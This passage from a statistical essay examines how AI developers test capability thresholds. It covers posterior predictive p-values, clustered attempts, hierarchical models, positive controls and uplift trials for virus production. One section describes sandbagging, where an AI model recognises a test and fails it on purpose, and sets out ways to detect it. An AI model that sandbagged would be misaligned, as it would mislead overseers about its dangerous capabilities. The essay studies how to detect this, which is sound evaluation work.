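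Hjort and colleagues found the same pattern when they checked 66 speed-of-light measurements from 1882 for asymmetry. As they strengthened the prior from the equivalent of half an observation to five observations, the posterior predictive p-value rose only from 0.216 to 0.249, while the recalibrated value rose from 0.067 to 0.107. They consider this sensitivity to the prior correct because they think the check assesses the prior and the statistical model together.

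That position is sensible if the analyst wants to test the prior as well. But a developer deciding about safeguards wants to test a claim about the AI model, and it would be odd for the result to depend on how plausible the developer finds a success rate of 2%. The ordinary rule-in test avoids this dependence and keeps false alarms below 5% for every rate under the threshold. When the data are a simple count and the null is just a limit on the rate, there is little reason to replace that test with a recalibrated check.

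Double simulation also requires a prior that produces believable data. Hjort and colleagues point out that the prior used by Gelman and colleagues for the life-insurance deaths implies that nearly everyone dies before 65. The real data outweigh this prior when the analyst fits the model, but datasets simulated from it are nonsense. They suggest using one prior to fit the model and a narrower, more realistic one for the calibration. This seems workable for evaluations, but a developer would have to justify two priors.

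### Simulating from the posterior instead

Drawing the parameters in step 2 from the posterior is one way to avoid implausible simulated data. *Posterior calibration of posterior predictive p-values* (2017) proposes this for cases without prior information, and states that the resulting p-value is uniform under the null.

Recalibration changes nothing in the 9-in-50 example. The recalibrated value is the chance that a dataset simulated from the posterior has nine or more successes, which is already the definition of the original posterior predictive p-value. The restricted check gives 0.031 before and after, and its false-alarm rates don't change. The same is true whenever the check uses a single summary of the data and a more extreme summary always gives a lower p-value.

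Hjort and colleagues had already considered and rejected this variant. In their example with ten observations from a bell-shaped distribution, they concluded that an analyst who used it would hardly ever find the data surprising, because the simulated datasets resemble the real one too closely.

The method can work better in other problems. Paganin and de Valpine (2023), in *Computational methods for fast Bayesian model assessment via calibrated posterior p-values*, also simulate from the posterior. They say the calibration should be fairly accurate if the chance of a low posterior predictive p-value is similar for all plausible parameter values. That condition fails here because the chance of nine or more successes is more than three times as high at a success rate of 10% as at 8%, and both rates are plausible under the restricted posterior.

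Paganin and de Valpine's main contribution is a faster method. Complex models usually need a long chain of simulated parameter values for each fit, which may take hours. Paganin and de Valpine run a long chain for the real data and only a short one for each simulated dataset. They start each short chain from the parameter values that generated its dataset, so it doesn't need time to find the right region. A chain equivalent to 50 to 200 independent draws can be enough, and they suggest starting with 50 to 100 simulated datasets. The method can reduce computing time tenfold or more.

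A rough estimate is often enough for checking a model. If the recalibrated value is 0.4, give or take 0.1, more computing won't change the conclusion. A gate needs a more precise estimate when the value is near the cut-off. With 100 simulated datasets, an estimate of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the developer couldn't tell which side of a nearby cut-off the true value was on. With 1,000 datasets, the standard error falls to about 0.007.

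### Removing the tested information from the fit

Bayarri and Berger designed the partial posterior predictive p-value to prevent the problem instead of correcting for it afterwards. The usual posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability of the data. They replace that probability with the probability of the data given the observed value of the test statistic.

Once we know that there were nine successes, only their order remains, and it gives no further information about the success rate if the attempts are independent and equally difficult. The partial posterior therefore equals the prior, and the p-value for the restricted model is 0.0087, the same as after double simulation. It also has the same 23% false-alarm rate just below the threshold.

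The method is more useful when the test statistic contains only some of the information about the parameters, as the largest group average did in Bayarri and Castellanos's simulations. Robins and colleagues proved that the partial p-value becomes uniform in large samples for a broad class of test statistics, while the posterior predictive p-value stays conservative if the statistic's expected value depends on the parameters.

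The first practical difficulty is that the analyst needs to know how probable the observed test statistic is at each parameter value, and complex models rarely have a formula for this. *Joint p-Values for Higher-Powered Bayesian Model Checking with Frequentist Guarantees* (Cademartori, 2023) notes that the usual estimates are poor for extreme values of the statistic, where errors can become enormous. The second difficulty is that the large-sample result assumes independent observations and a fixed number of parameters. A statistical model that gives every task its own difficulty gains a parameter with each new task, so the result may never apply, however many tasks the developer adds.

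### One random draw, or several statistics at once

Cademartori also discusses the sampled p-value, which takes much less computation because it needs no extra fits. The analyst draws a single parameter value from the posterior and calculates an ordinary p-value as if that value were the true one. For continuous data, this p-value is exactly uniform on average over the prior, even in small samples.

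The drawback is that the p-value is random. With nine successes in 50 and the restricted model, a draw of 9.5% gives a p-value of 0.044 and a draw of 8% gives 0.017. About 15% of draws give a p-value above 0.05. Two auditors with the same data could therefore disagree about whether the gate had tripped, and a developer that disliked the result could draw again.

Cademartori proposes a joint p-value for testing several features of the data at once. It is the posterior probability that replicated data are more extreme than the real data on every chosen statistic. This probability shrinks as the analyst adds statistics, even if the model is true, so a small value means little by itself. Cademartori derives an upper limit on how often a true model would produce a value that small, again on average over the prior. Calculating the limit requires many simulations but no new fits.

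In one of Cademartori's examples, 100 observations come from a skewed distribution, but the fitted model allows only symmetric ones. The test statistics are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the data.

| Method | Lowest 5% | Highest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive p-value | 0.067 | 0.027 |
| Sampled p-value (median) | 0.039 | 0.018 |
| Double simulation | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| Partial posterior predictive p-value | 0.021 | 0.009 |
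| Joint p-value (upper limit, both together) | 0.009 | 0.009 |

The joint p-value does as well as the best single result and, unlike the single results, already accounts for testing two statistics. It works because the model can fit one end of the data only by fitting the other end worse. When the chosen statistics already tend to move in opposite directions under the model, the limit can get worse with each statistic the analyst adds. A gate on a single success count uses only one statistic, so the joint p-value doesn't apply.

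Cademartori argues more broadly that posterior predictive p-values usually become more conservative as analysts add parameters to a model. An analyst who keeps extending a model until it passes its checks may end up with one that hardly any data could contradict. The bird data are consistent with this, since the twelve-parameter model's p-values were bunched more tightly than the two-parameter model's.

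### Two proposals from 2025

Covington and Miller (2025) use the fact that, if parameters come from the prior and data from the statistical model, a single posterior draw has the same distribution as a prior draw. They rewrite every random part of the model, including the parameters, as a number that should be uniform between 0 and 1. They then take a posterior draw and test whether these numbers look uniform. An analyst can test any group of them separately, which helps locate a fault.

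With nine successes in 50, about 27% of draws from the restricted posterior fall in the top 5% of the prior, which covers rates above 9.5%. A single draw would therefore reveal the conflict often, but not reliably. The guarantee is exact for one draw and holds on average over the prior. Combining many draws makes the answer less random, but the guarantee is then only approximate.

*Asymptotic well-calibration of the posterior predictive p-value* (Shen, 2025) keeps the ordinary posterior predictive p-value but uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic as the test statistic. This is the largest gap, across all possible values, between the proportion of observations at or below a value and the proportion the fitted model predicts. Shen proves that with this statistic the p-value becomes uniform in large samples. The fit has already adjusted for the parameters, so small errors in estimating them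 have little effect on how large a gap to expect.

In Shen's simulations, the p-values were close to uniform with as few as ten observations when the prior was reasonable. With a badly chosen prior, they were too small in small samples, which would lead to rejecting a true model too often, but they were approximately uniform at 500 observations. The results were less sensitive to a bad prior when the test statistic used a standard estimate that ignores the prior.

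Shen's theorem requires continuous measurements, so it doesn't apply to a count of successes. A developer could use it to check an assumed distribution for the time an AI model takes to complete a task, if the runs are independent.

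## Testing the assumptions behind both numbers

A rule-out p-value and a crossing probability usually come from the same statistical model of the attempts, so if that model is wrong, both numbers are too. The usual model assumes the attempts are independent. A developer that treats the result as evidence about danger also assumes that its evaluators drew out the AI model's full ability and that the tasks resemble the threat.

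### Twenty successes on two tasks

Suppose a developer gives an AI model ten attempts at each of ten hacking tasks and sets the threshold at a 30% success rate. The AI model succeeds in 20 of the 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the rule-out p-value is 0.016 and the crossing probability with a flat prior is 0.014. The AI model would pass a 5% gate on either number.

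Suppose that all 20 successes came from two tasks, which the AI model solved every time, and that it never solved the other eight. The last nine attempts at each task had the same result as the first, so they added almost no information. The evidence is closer to 2 successes in 10 than to 20 in 100. For 2 in 10, the p-value is 0.38 and the crossing probability is 0.31, and neither is low enough to clear the AI model.

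A posterior predictive check can catch this if it uses the right test statistic. The total number of successes is useless, since the fitted model reproduces it easily and the p-value is 0.51. The variance in the number of successes per task works much better. It is about 18 in the real data, but in data simulated from the fitted model it averages 1.6 and rarely exceeds 5, so the p-value is practically zero.

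The check is meant to detect this kind of problem. The low power that Bayarri and Castellanos found is not a concern here, because the fitted model's only adjustable parameter is the success rate, and no success rate can produce so much variance. The expected variance is highest at a 50% success rate, where it is only 2.5.

The table compares three ways in which 20 successes might fall across the ten tasks.

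| Successes on each task | Check on the total | Variance between tasks | Check on the variance | Attempts' worth of evidence | Rule-out p-value after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 | 0.51 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 100 | 0.016 |
| 6, 5, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.51 | 4.4 | 0.005 | About 36 | About 0.1 |
| 10, 10, and eight zeros | 0.51 | 17.8 | Practically zero | About 10 | 0.38 |

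The middle row doesn't look alarming, and a developer could correctly attribute it to some tasks being harder than others. But this variation in difficulty still raises the p-value from 0.016 to about 0.1, so the AI model no longer passes the gate.

### What a hundred attempts are worth

The adjustment in the table divides the number of attempts by the design effect to get the effective sample size. For m attempts per task, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation between attempts that comes from differences between tasks. If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and every attempt counts in full. If ρ is 1, as when all attempts at a task have the same result, ten attempts per task give a design effect of 10.

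For counts like these, dividing the observed variance between tasks by the expected variance gives a rough estimate of the design effect. In the middle row that is 4.4/1.6, or about 2.8, which leaves an effective sample size of 36. Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in a binomial formula is only a first approximation, and prefers a model that includes the correlation directly.

Real evaluations of AI agents are often closer to the bottom row than the top. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that require tools. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.304, for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, to 0.774, for GPT-5 on the easiest. With ten attempts per task, 100 attempts would be equivalent to about 27 independent attempts at the lower correlation and 13 at the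 higher.

They describe a high correlation as good reliability because it means the agent behaves consistently. That is reasonable when choosing an agent to deploy, but when estimating a success rate across many tasks, a high correlation means that repeating an attempt adds little information.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* that repeating runs on the same problems added little precision. They ran 16 AI models five times on each of 99 programming problems, and on average a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence intervals by only 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. They used a fairly low randomness setting and note that repetition would be more useful with more random output.

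Adding tasks helps much more than repeating them. For a total of 400 attempts on tasks that differ a lot in difficulty, Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 each. But tasks cost money to build. By Zhou and colleagues' formula, repeating problems becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 attempts. If a new simulated network cost as much as 1,000 attempts and hacking tasks varied as Zhou and colleagues' programming problems did, the best number of attempts per network would be about 17. So AISI's practice of running ten or so attempts on an expensive simulation isn't wasteful, but one simulation can't show how much results vary between simulations.

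Clustering is especially dangerous when an AI model never succeeds, because the results then have no variance to check. Suppose the AI model fails all 30 attempts and the threshold is a 10% success rate. If the attempts are independent, the p-value is 0.9^30, or 0.042, and the AI model passes. But if it made ten attempts at each of three tasks, and it either always solves a given task or never does, the p-value is 0.9^3, or 0.73. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the p-value is still about 0.4. The developer can't tell from the data which of these is right, and so has to estimate the correlation from earlier AI models that sometimes succeeded.

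Published results often leave out what readers need to make this correction. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, but didn't report how many of those were harmful. In one of the four cases, about half the responses were bad. Readers therefore can't work out from the card what share of all responses were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

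### Giving each task its own success rate

A hierarchical model deals with the problem directly by giving each task its own success rate, drawn from a shared distribution. The analyst estimates the average and spread of that distribution from the data, together with the rates for the individual tasks. Estimates for tasks with few attempts also use data from the other tasks, which moves them towards the average. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

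If the shared distribution is Beta(a, b), the model is beta-binomial and the intraclass correlation is 1/(a + b + 1). When all the successes fall on two tasks, the fitted a and b are close to zero and the correlation is close to one. With a flat prior on the average rate and a vague prior on the spread, the crossing probability for the 30% threshold is then about 0.25, compared with 0.014 under the model that treated all 100 attempts alike.

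*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a paper and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, applies models of this kind to AI evaluations. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. A simple average over all the answers is about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is about two-thirds, midway between the two domain scores. If a developer had set a threshold at 75% and used the simple average, whether the AI model crossed it would have depended on how many questions each domain happened to contain.

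Their agent example used four AI models on 165 GAIA tasks, with ten repeats and 11,650 observations in all. On most tasks, an AI model either always passed or always failed. A beta-binomial model predicted the data better than an ordinary binomial model.

*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover real software vulnerabilities, also found that a beta-binomial model fitted repeated attempts much better, by about seven standard errors. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek report that standard methods substantially underestimate uncertainty on a mathematics competition and a set of agent tasks, although the ranking of the AI models stays almost the same. The error might therefore not matter for a leaderboard, but it matters a great deal for a gate, which depends on the uncertainty.

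These comparisons show which of two statistical models predicts better, but the better one could still be poor, so a posterior predictive check is still needed. Luettgau and colleagues mention these checks in their workflow but don't cover them. A developer could rerun the check on the variance between tasks with the hierarchical model, this time simulating new tasks as well as new attempts. The model should now pass, but that would be weak evidence that it fits, because it has a parameter for that variance. A more useful statistic would measure something the model has no parameter for, such as whether successes cluster among tasks that share software.

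The main alternative is the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole tasks and keeps all the attempts at each. In the two-task example it gives a 95% interval from 0% to 50%, while an ordinary interval that pools the attempts runs from about 13% to 29%. If there are several levels of grouping, the analyst should resample every level. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, simulated an evaluation of agents that operate phone apps. Resampling just the attempts produced 95% intervals that contained the true score only 17% of the time. Resampling the app settings as well raised this to 56%, and resampling the tasks too brought it to 95%.

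*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compared hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap and two simpler methods. The simpler methods ignored the grouping in the data and gave biased estimates that could make AI models look different when they weren't. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of how much reasoning effort helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

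A hierarchical model gives stable estimates with little data, which is an advantage when each attempt is expensive. But that stability comes partly from the prior and the shared distribution, which constrain the estimates, and if those are badly chosen, the estimates can be stable and wrong. With only ten tasks, a developer would do well to report the results of both methods. If the results fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the developer needs more tasks.

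### The same tasks or new ones

Whether clustering makes the pooled numbers too confident depends on whether the threshold concerns new problems or the ones already tested. Zhou and colleagues found that intervals from pooled runs were about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for the average over the same 99 problems.

The two-task example works the same way. The AI model's average over these ten tasks is very close to 20%, and this is more certain than 100 independent attempts could make it. The uncertainty is about how the model would do on other tasks. Capability thresholds describe an ability rather than performance on a particular set of tasks, so the wider interval is usually the right one.

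An average may not be the right summary either. An AI model that reliably breaks into two kinds of network is a different threat from one that breaks into any network a fifth of the time. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives every task a separate success rate and estimates how many of those rates exceed a chosen level. Suppose an AI model attempts ten tasks ten times each and succeeds 20 times in total, and each task's success rate has a flat prior. If the model succeeds every time on two tasks and never on the others, there is a 99.5% probability that exactly two tasks have a true success rate above 50%. If it instead succeeds twice on every task, there is a 72% probability that no task has a true rate above 50%. The method assumes the tasks are independent, so it can't be used to predict performance on an eleventh.

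### Whether the method could have found the ability

Even a perfect statistical model of the attempts describes only the performance that the evaluators' method elicited, as GPT-4 Turbo's two results on buffer overflows showed. In Luettgau and colleagues' agent data, more reasoning effort raised o3-mini's success rate at every level of difficulty, and o1's on easy and medium tasks. If a developer tested o3-mini only at low effort, no posterior predictive check would reveal the underestimate, because a statistical model with a low success rate would fit the low scores.

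Running the same method on an AI model known to have the ability, which Kaur calls a positive control, shows how often the method misses it. If the method often fails on that AI model, its failure on a new one is weak evidence that the new one lacks the ability. The table starts from Kaur's example of expert attackers, with success rates of 90% and 10%, and varies both rates. It shows how much one failed attempt to elicit the ability should move someone who starts with even odds. Kaur measures the evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the AI model is dangerous.

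| Success on a dangerous model | Success on an acceptable model | Evidence from one failure | Probability of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.85 bits | 36% |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 bits | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | None | 50% |

A high success rate on the control is not enough to make a team's failure informative. In the last row, the team succeeds 90% of the time on a dangerous AI model and just as often on an acceptable one, so its failure is no evidence either way. This could happen if the graders accept harmless answers as dangerous.

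Controls need enough runs, too. If the method succeeds in 9 of 10 runs on the dangerous AI model, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 61%. At that rate, one failure on the new AI model would reduce the odds of danger by a factor of only 2.3, compared with 9 at a rate of 90%.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests comparing the evaluators' labour and skills with those of the people likely to misuse the AI model. A hundred full-time contractors could reasonably stand in for lone terrorists, but not for the whole research community, which could keep improving an AI model for years once anyone can download it. If the developer keeps the AI model on its own servers, it can repeat the test as methods improve, so a clearance should have an expiry date.

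### When the AI model holds back

An AI model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it recognises a test and decides once to fail every task, all its attempts form a single cluster, however many tasks the developer uses.

If a dangerous AI model has a 10% chance of sandbagging, it has at least a 10% chance of failing every attempt, however many it makes. A valid rule-out p-value therefore can't go below 0.10. For someone who starts with even odds that the model is dangerous, the crossing probability can't go below about 9%. Neither number could pass a 5% gate until the developer had evidence that the chance of sandbagging was below about 5%. Kaur makes a similar but more general argument that a single strategic policy limits how much information any combination of tests can provide.

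Kaur writes that AI models can strategically underperform, or sandbag, on tests they detect. Redwood Research thought much weaker models probably couldn't do this reliably, but that is no longer a safe assumption. A model that can sandbag won't necessarily do it, so a developer needs evidence about the particular model it is testing.

Redwood Research describes several warning signs, including an AI model failing easy tasks while solving harder ones, or scoring well below the trend of its predecessors. A developer could test for both statistically. For the first, it could use the difference in success between easy and hard tasks as the test statistic. For the second, it could compare the score with a prior based on earlier AI models, as Greenland wanted to do with the measurement of 500. Neither check would help much with an ability that nobody knows how to predict.

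If an AI model sandbags on only a few tasks, the gap between its performance on those tasks and on others may stand out. If it sandbags on many, ordinary training may remove the habit, since training rewards good performance.

The developer can also train the AI model directly on the dangerous task and see whether its score jumps. This works if the AI model sandbags on the training tasks as well as the test tasks, and if the training rewards its best performance. Redwood Research gives an example where the first condition might fail. Suppose there are ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing. If the AI model sandbags on only one task, and that task is in the test half, training will never correct the sandbagging. Training can also fail for more ordinary reasons. For instance, learning to imitate human solutions might make an AI model worse at a task it would naturally solve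 another way.

An ordinary positive control can be misleading here because the control may be an AI model that cooperates. Kaur points out that the measured success rate would then be too high. A stricter control would be a capable AI model that the developer has trained to hide the ability. If evaluators who don't know about this training can't bring the ability out, their failure to find it in the new AI model provides very little evidence about whether that model is sandbagging.

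### Whether the tasks match the threat

The last assumption is that the tasks represent the threat the threshold describes. In Redwood Research's breakdown, the developer defines the risk, builds a proxy task, elicits the AI model's best performance on it, and extrapolates from that performance to the risk. The p-value and the crossing probability account for uncertainty in the measurement but not in the extrapolation.

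A high score can be misleading. D'Oro and colleagues recorded an AI model's successful sequences of clicks and keystrokes on a set of desktop tasks, then replayed them with a small script that did not use any information from the screen. The script scored 71.1%, and the model scored 70.6%. On phone tasks whose data and appearance changed each time, the script scored only 6.9%, while the model scored 45.7%. A model that had memorised solutions to a fixed hacking test might similarly cause a false alarm. The developer can check for memorisation by changing the details of the tasks and seeing whether the score drops.

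Low scores are the more worrying case for safety. Suppose an AI model fails all 500 hacking tasks in a test but can reliably attack industrial control systems, which none of the tasks involve. A rule-out test with a 1% threshold gives a p-value of 0.007, so the model passes. Attackers who learn about this gap in the test will use the model only for those attacks. Kaur shows mathematically that, without an assumption linking the test to real use, a perfect result on the test puts no limit on the harm rate outside it.

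Kaur also tried to measure the gap and found that prompts within two standard sets of harmful requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to real users' messages. Because most users aren't attackers, this is limited evidence that the prompts differ from real attacks, and Kaur doesn't claim that they do. Testing that would take a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur doesn't know of a public one.

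A Bayesian can at least include this doubt in the calculation, whereas the rule-out p-value cannot include it. Suppose the crossing probability on the proxy task is 2%, but the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the task misses the real threat, and would in that case put the probability of danger at 30%. The overall probability is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30%, or 7.6%. The doubt about the task contributes 6 points, so running more attempts could never bring the total below 6%. But the 20% and the 30% are only one person's judgement, and a developer that wanted to pass its gate could choose smaller numbers, so it should publish them separately from the 2%.

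Medicine has had a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, such as judging a drug by a blood test instead of by survival. Kaur notes that a surrogate is good evidence only if it predicts the outcome that matters in the relevant population. For AI evaluations, that would mean checking whether models that score higher on the proxy task also give people more help with the real one. Luettgau and colleagues suggest using automated tests to predict the results of human trials, which would require both kinds of result for the same models.

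## Reading a human trial both ways

An AI model can do well on a biology test without being much use to a person in a laboratory. Uplift trials measure that usefulness directly by comparing people who have AI help with people who don't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a primary term because it specifies neither the study's design nor the quantity being estimated. The trial by Hong and colleagues reports both p-values and posterior probabilities for the same participants, and the two seem to conflict.

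### Four of 77 and five of 76

The trial ran from June to August 2025. The 153 novices worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions, with no instruction except safety training and an introduction to using AI. Everyone could use the internet, and the AI group could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The staff who assessed the work didn't know which group anyone was in.

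To meet the primary outcome, which Hong and colleagues chose before the trial, a participant had to complete cell culture, molecular cloning and production of a harmless virus. Together, these tasks model the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The table shows how many people succeeded.

| Task | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Ratio of success rates | One-sided p-value |
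|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 63 | 59 | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 53 | 42 | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 | 14 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 14 | 9 | 1.54 | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 | 1.58 | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 | 0.759 |

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test. Nine people completed all three core tasks. If AI made no difference, each of them was about equally likely to be in either group, and the chance that four or more would be in the AI group is 0.759. This works like a rule-in test where any help from AI would cross the threshold, and it gives no reason to think AI helped.

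The test had little chance of finding a moderate effect, though. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were around 6%. Because the internet group had five successes, the AI group would have needed 13, or 2.6 times the success rate, for a p-value below 0.05. They estimated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

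### Why the posterior looks so different

Hong and colleagues also fitted a hierarchical model to all five tasks. It gave a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks, with a 77.8% probability that AI helped. For a typical task outside the trial, the ratio was 1.42 and the probability was 85.5%. The 95% credible interval, which contains 95% of the posterior probability, ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

The difference between p-values and posteriors explains little of the conflict. If we use only the nine people who completed the core tasks and give each group's success rate a flat prior, the probability that AI helped is about 37%. The probability that it didn't is about 63%, which is not far from the p-value of 0.759. Most of the remaining gap exists because Fisher's test includes the full probability of the observed split in the p-value. Including only half of that probability would lower the p-value to about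 0.63.

The increase from 37% to 78% must therefore come from the extra data and the assumptions that connect them. Only nine people completed the core sequence, but participants completed 279 individual tasks, 150 with AI and 129 without. The test on the primary outcome leaves out most of this information, because it counts someone who grew cells and produced virus but failed at cloning the same as someone who gave up in the first week.

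The hierarchical model's main assumption is that AI's effects on different tasks resemble one another. The AI group did slightly worse at cloning, but the model pulls that estimate towards the better results on other tasks. This matters because anyone making a virus this way must succeed at cloning, however good they are at cell culture. The tasks also overlapped, since participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production. Some of the AI group's lead in virus production may therefore be its lead in cell culture counted again.

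A separate Bayesian analysis of partial progress through four of the tasks gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, which would happen about 5 times in a million if the steps were independent coin tosses. But the steps aren't independent, because people only reach a late step by passing the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to persist. Active Site ran the trial, and its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes the results as suggesting "a positive trend", which seems fair.

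### Did AI at least double success?

Suppose a developer's threshold is that AI at least doubles novices' success rate. The p-value of 0.759 doesn't test this because its null hypothesis is that AI doesn't help at all. The 77.8% probability doesn't measure it either, because it includes even a 1% improvement. The developer would have to redo both calculations for a doubling.

The null hypothesis of a rule-out test is that AI at least doubles the success rate. If AI exactly doubled the rate, about two-thirds of the people who completed the core tasks should be in the AI group. The chance of finding four or fewer of the nine in that group would then be about 0.14. The approximate method behind the paper's interval gives about 0.07. By either method, the developer can't rule out a doubling at the 5% level.

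The crossing probability is the posterior probability that the ratio is 2 or more. Hong and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.69 to 2.35 for the core tasks. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale with that interval reproduces their 78%, so it should also give reasonable estimates for other ratios.

| Question about the core tasks | Nine completions, flat priors | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|
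| Does AI help at all? | 37% | 78% |
| Does it at least double success? | About 7% | About 7% |
| Does it increase success at least fivefold? | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The two analyses give different answers about whether AI helped, but their probabilities of more than a doubling (a ratio above 2) happen to match. This is because the estimate from the nine completions is lower but more uncertain than the hierarchical model's. For a typical task outside the trial, the same approximation gives a probability of about 13% that the ratio is above 2.

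A fivefold increase is also a relevant threshold, because forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a future finding of that size with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A developer with that threshold could use any of these numbers to clear the mid-2025 models.

The conclusion also depends on whether the threshold is a ratio or a difference. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the other group's, with a 95% interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. The trial therefore rules out a gain of ten percentage points but not a doubling, because doubling a rate of 6.6% adds only 6.6 points. It also rules out a gain of 15 points, which Luca Righetti, one of its authors, gives as an example of a larger effect in a post for METR (2026).

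If AI has no effect, a trial with these success rates would need roughly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate. Easier tasks would require fewer people, but they can't be too easy. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so AI help could not have doubled that rate.

### A model chosen after the results

Hong and colleagues label the hierarchical analysis as post hoc, meaning that they decided on it after seeing the results. They compared four statistical models, which differed in whether they allowed for each participant's skill and whether they pooled across tasks. They chose among them by cross-validation, which scores how well a model predicts each observation from the others.

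Allowing for skill improved the score by about 54 points, while pooling improved it by only about 2. The scores had standard errors of about 16, so there was good evidence for including skill but very little for assuming that AI's effects on different tasks are similar. All four models gave broadly similar overall estimates, but their estimates for individual tasks differed.

This agreement is reassuring about the choice among the four models, but less so about the decision to combine the tasks, which the authors might not have made if the primary outcome had given a clear answer. A posterior predictive check would help, by simulating the trial from the fitted model to see how often the two groups produce counts like 4 and 5 for the full sequence. The authors describe checking that the fitting algorithm converged, but not a check of this kind.

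The p-value for the primary outcome is less open to selective reporting than the p-values for individual tasks. The researchers switched to Fisher's test from one that works poorly with so few successes, and they lowered the bar for virus production, but they made both changes before they knew who was in which group. For cell culture, one of the individual tasks, the p-value falls from 0.059 to 0.025 if we count only the 128 people who attended nearly every session. The researchers did not correct for testing four tasks separately, and a Bonferroni correction would raise the 0.025 to 0.10.

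Neither reading transfers easily to a newer AI model. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the cloning task using participants' notebooks and AI conversations. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct DNA fragments, but many had also requested wrong ones. Only 29 used the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The AI models made consequential mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues say 2026 models no longer make.

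This recoding leaves the final success counts unchanged, but it weakens the analysis of partial progress, which counted requesting the correct fragments as a step. The recoding also suggests that a posterior from this trial would be too optimistic as a prior for a 2026 model. Companies released four new frontier models during the trial, and Righetti recommends repeating such trials about every six months.

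### Twelve assisted biologists and six controls

For its April system card, Anthropic ran a much smaller trial with Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a full protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic said it would consider the result notable if the assisted group averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

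The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures. The best protocol had two, and at most two people had fewer than four. Given these facts, the standard error is at most about 0.7, so the average is more than three standard errors above the line of 1.8. Twelve people are therefore enough to conclude that the average for similar biologists under these conditions is above 1.8.

But an average may be the wrong thing to measure, since a single person with a working protocol could be dangerous. If one in ten such biologists could write a flawless protocol with the model's help, a group of 12 would still include no one who could 28% of the time. At the 5% level, the trial only rules out rates above about 22%. A companion trial asked ten biologists to plan a catastrophic attack, and even one credible plan that relied heavily on the model would have been notable. None of them produced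 one, but that would happen 35% of the time even if one in ten could.

Anthropic also writes that the assisted group's protocols were "significantly better" than those of six people with only the internet, but doesn't name a test or give a p-value in the text. Six controls can be enough to detect a large difference, but not to measure it precisely. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of two failures, the 95% interval for the difference extends about two failures in each direction.

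Comparisons with earlier AI models are even harder to interpret. People using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. But the Opus 4.5 group had four days to use their 16 hours, and the other groups had three. With ten people per group, the older model's apparent advantage could come from the extra day or from chance.

### What the newer trials report

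The largest of the 2026 trials comes from Amazon. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without access to an unreleased AI model. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

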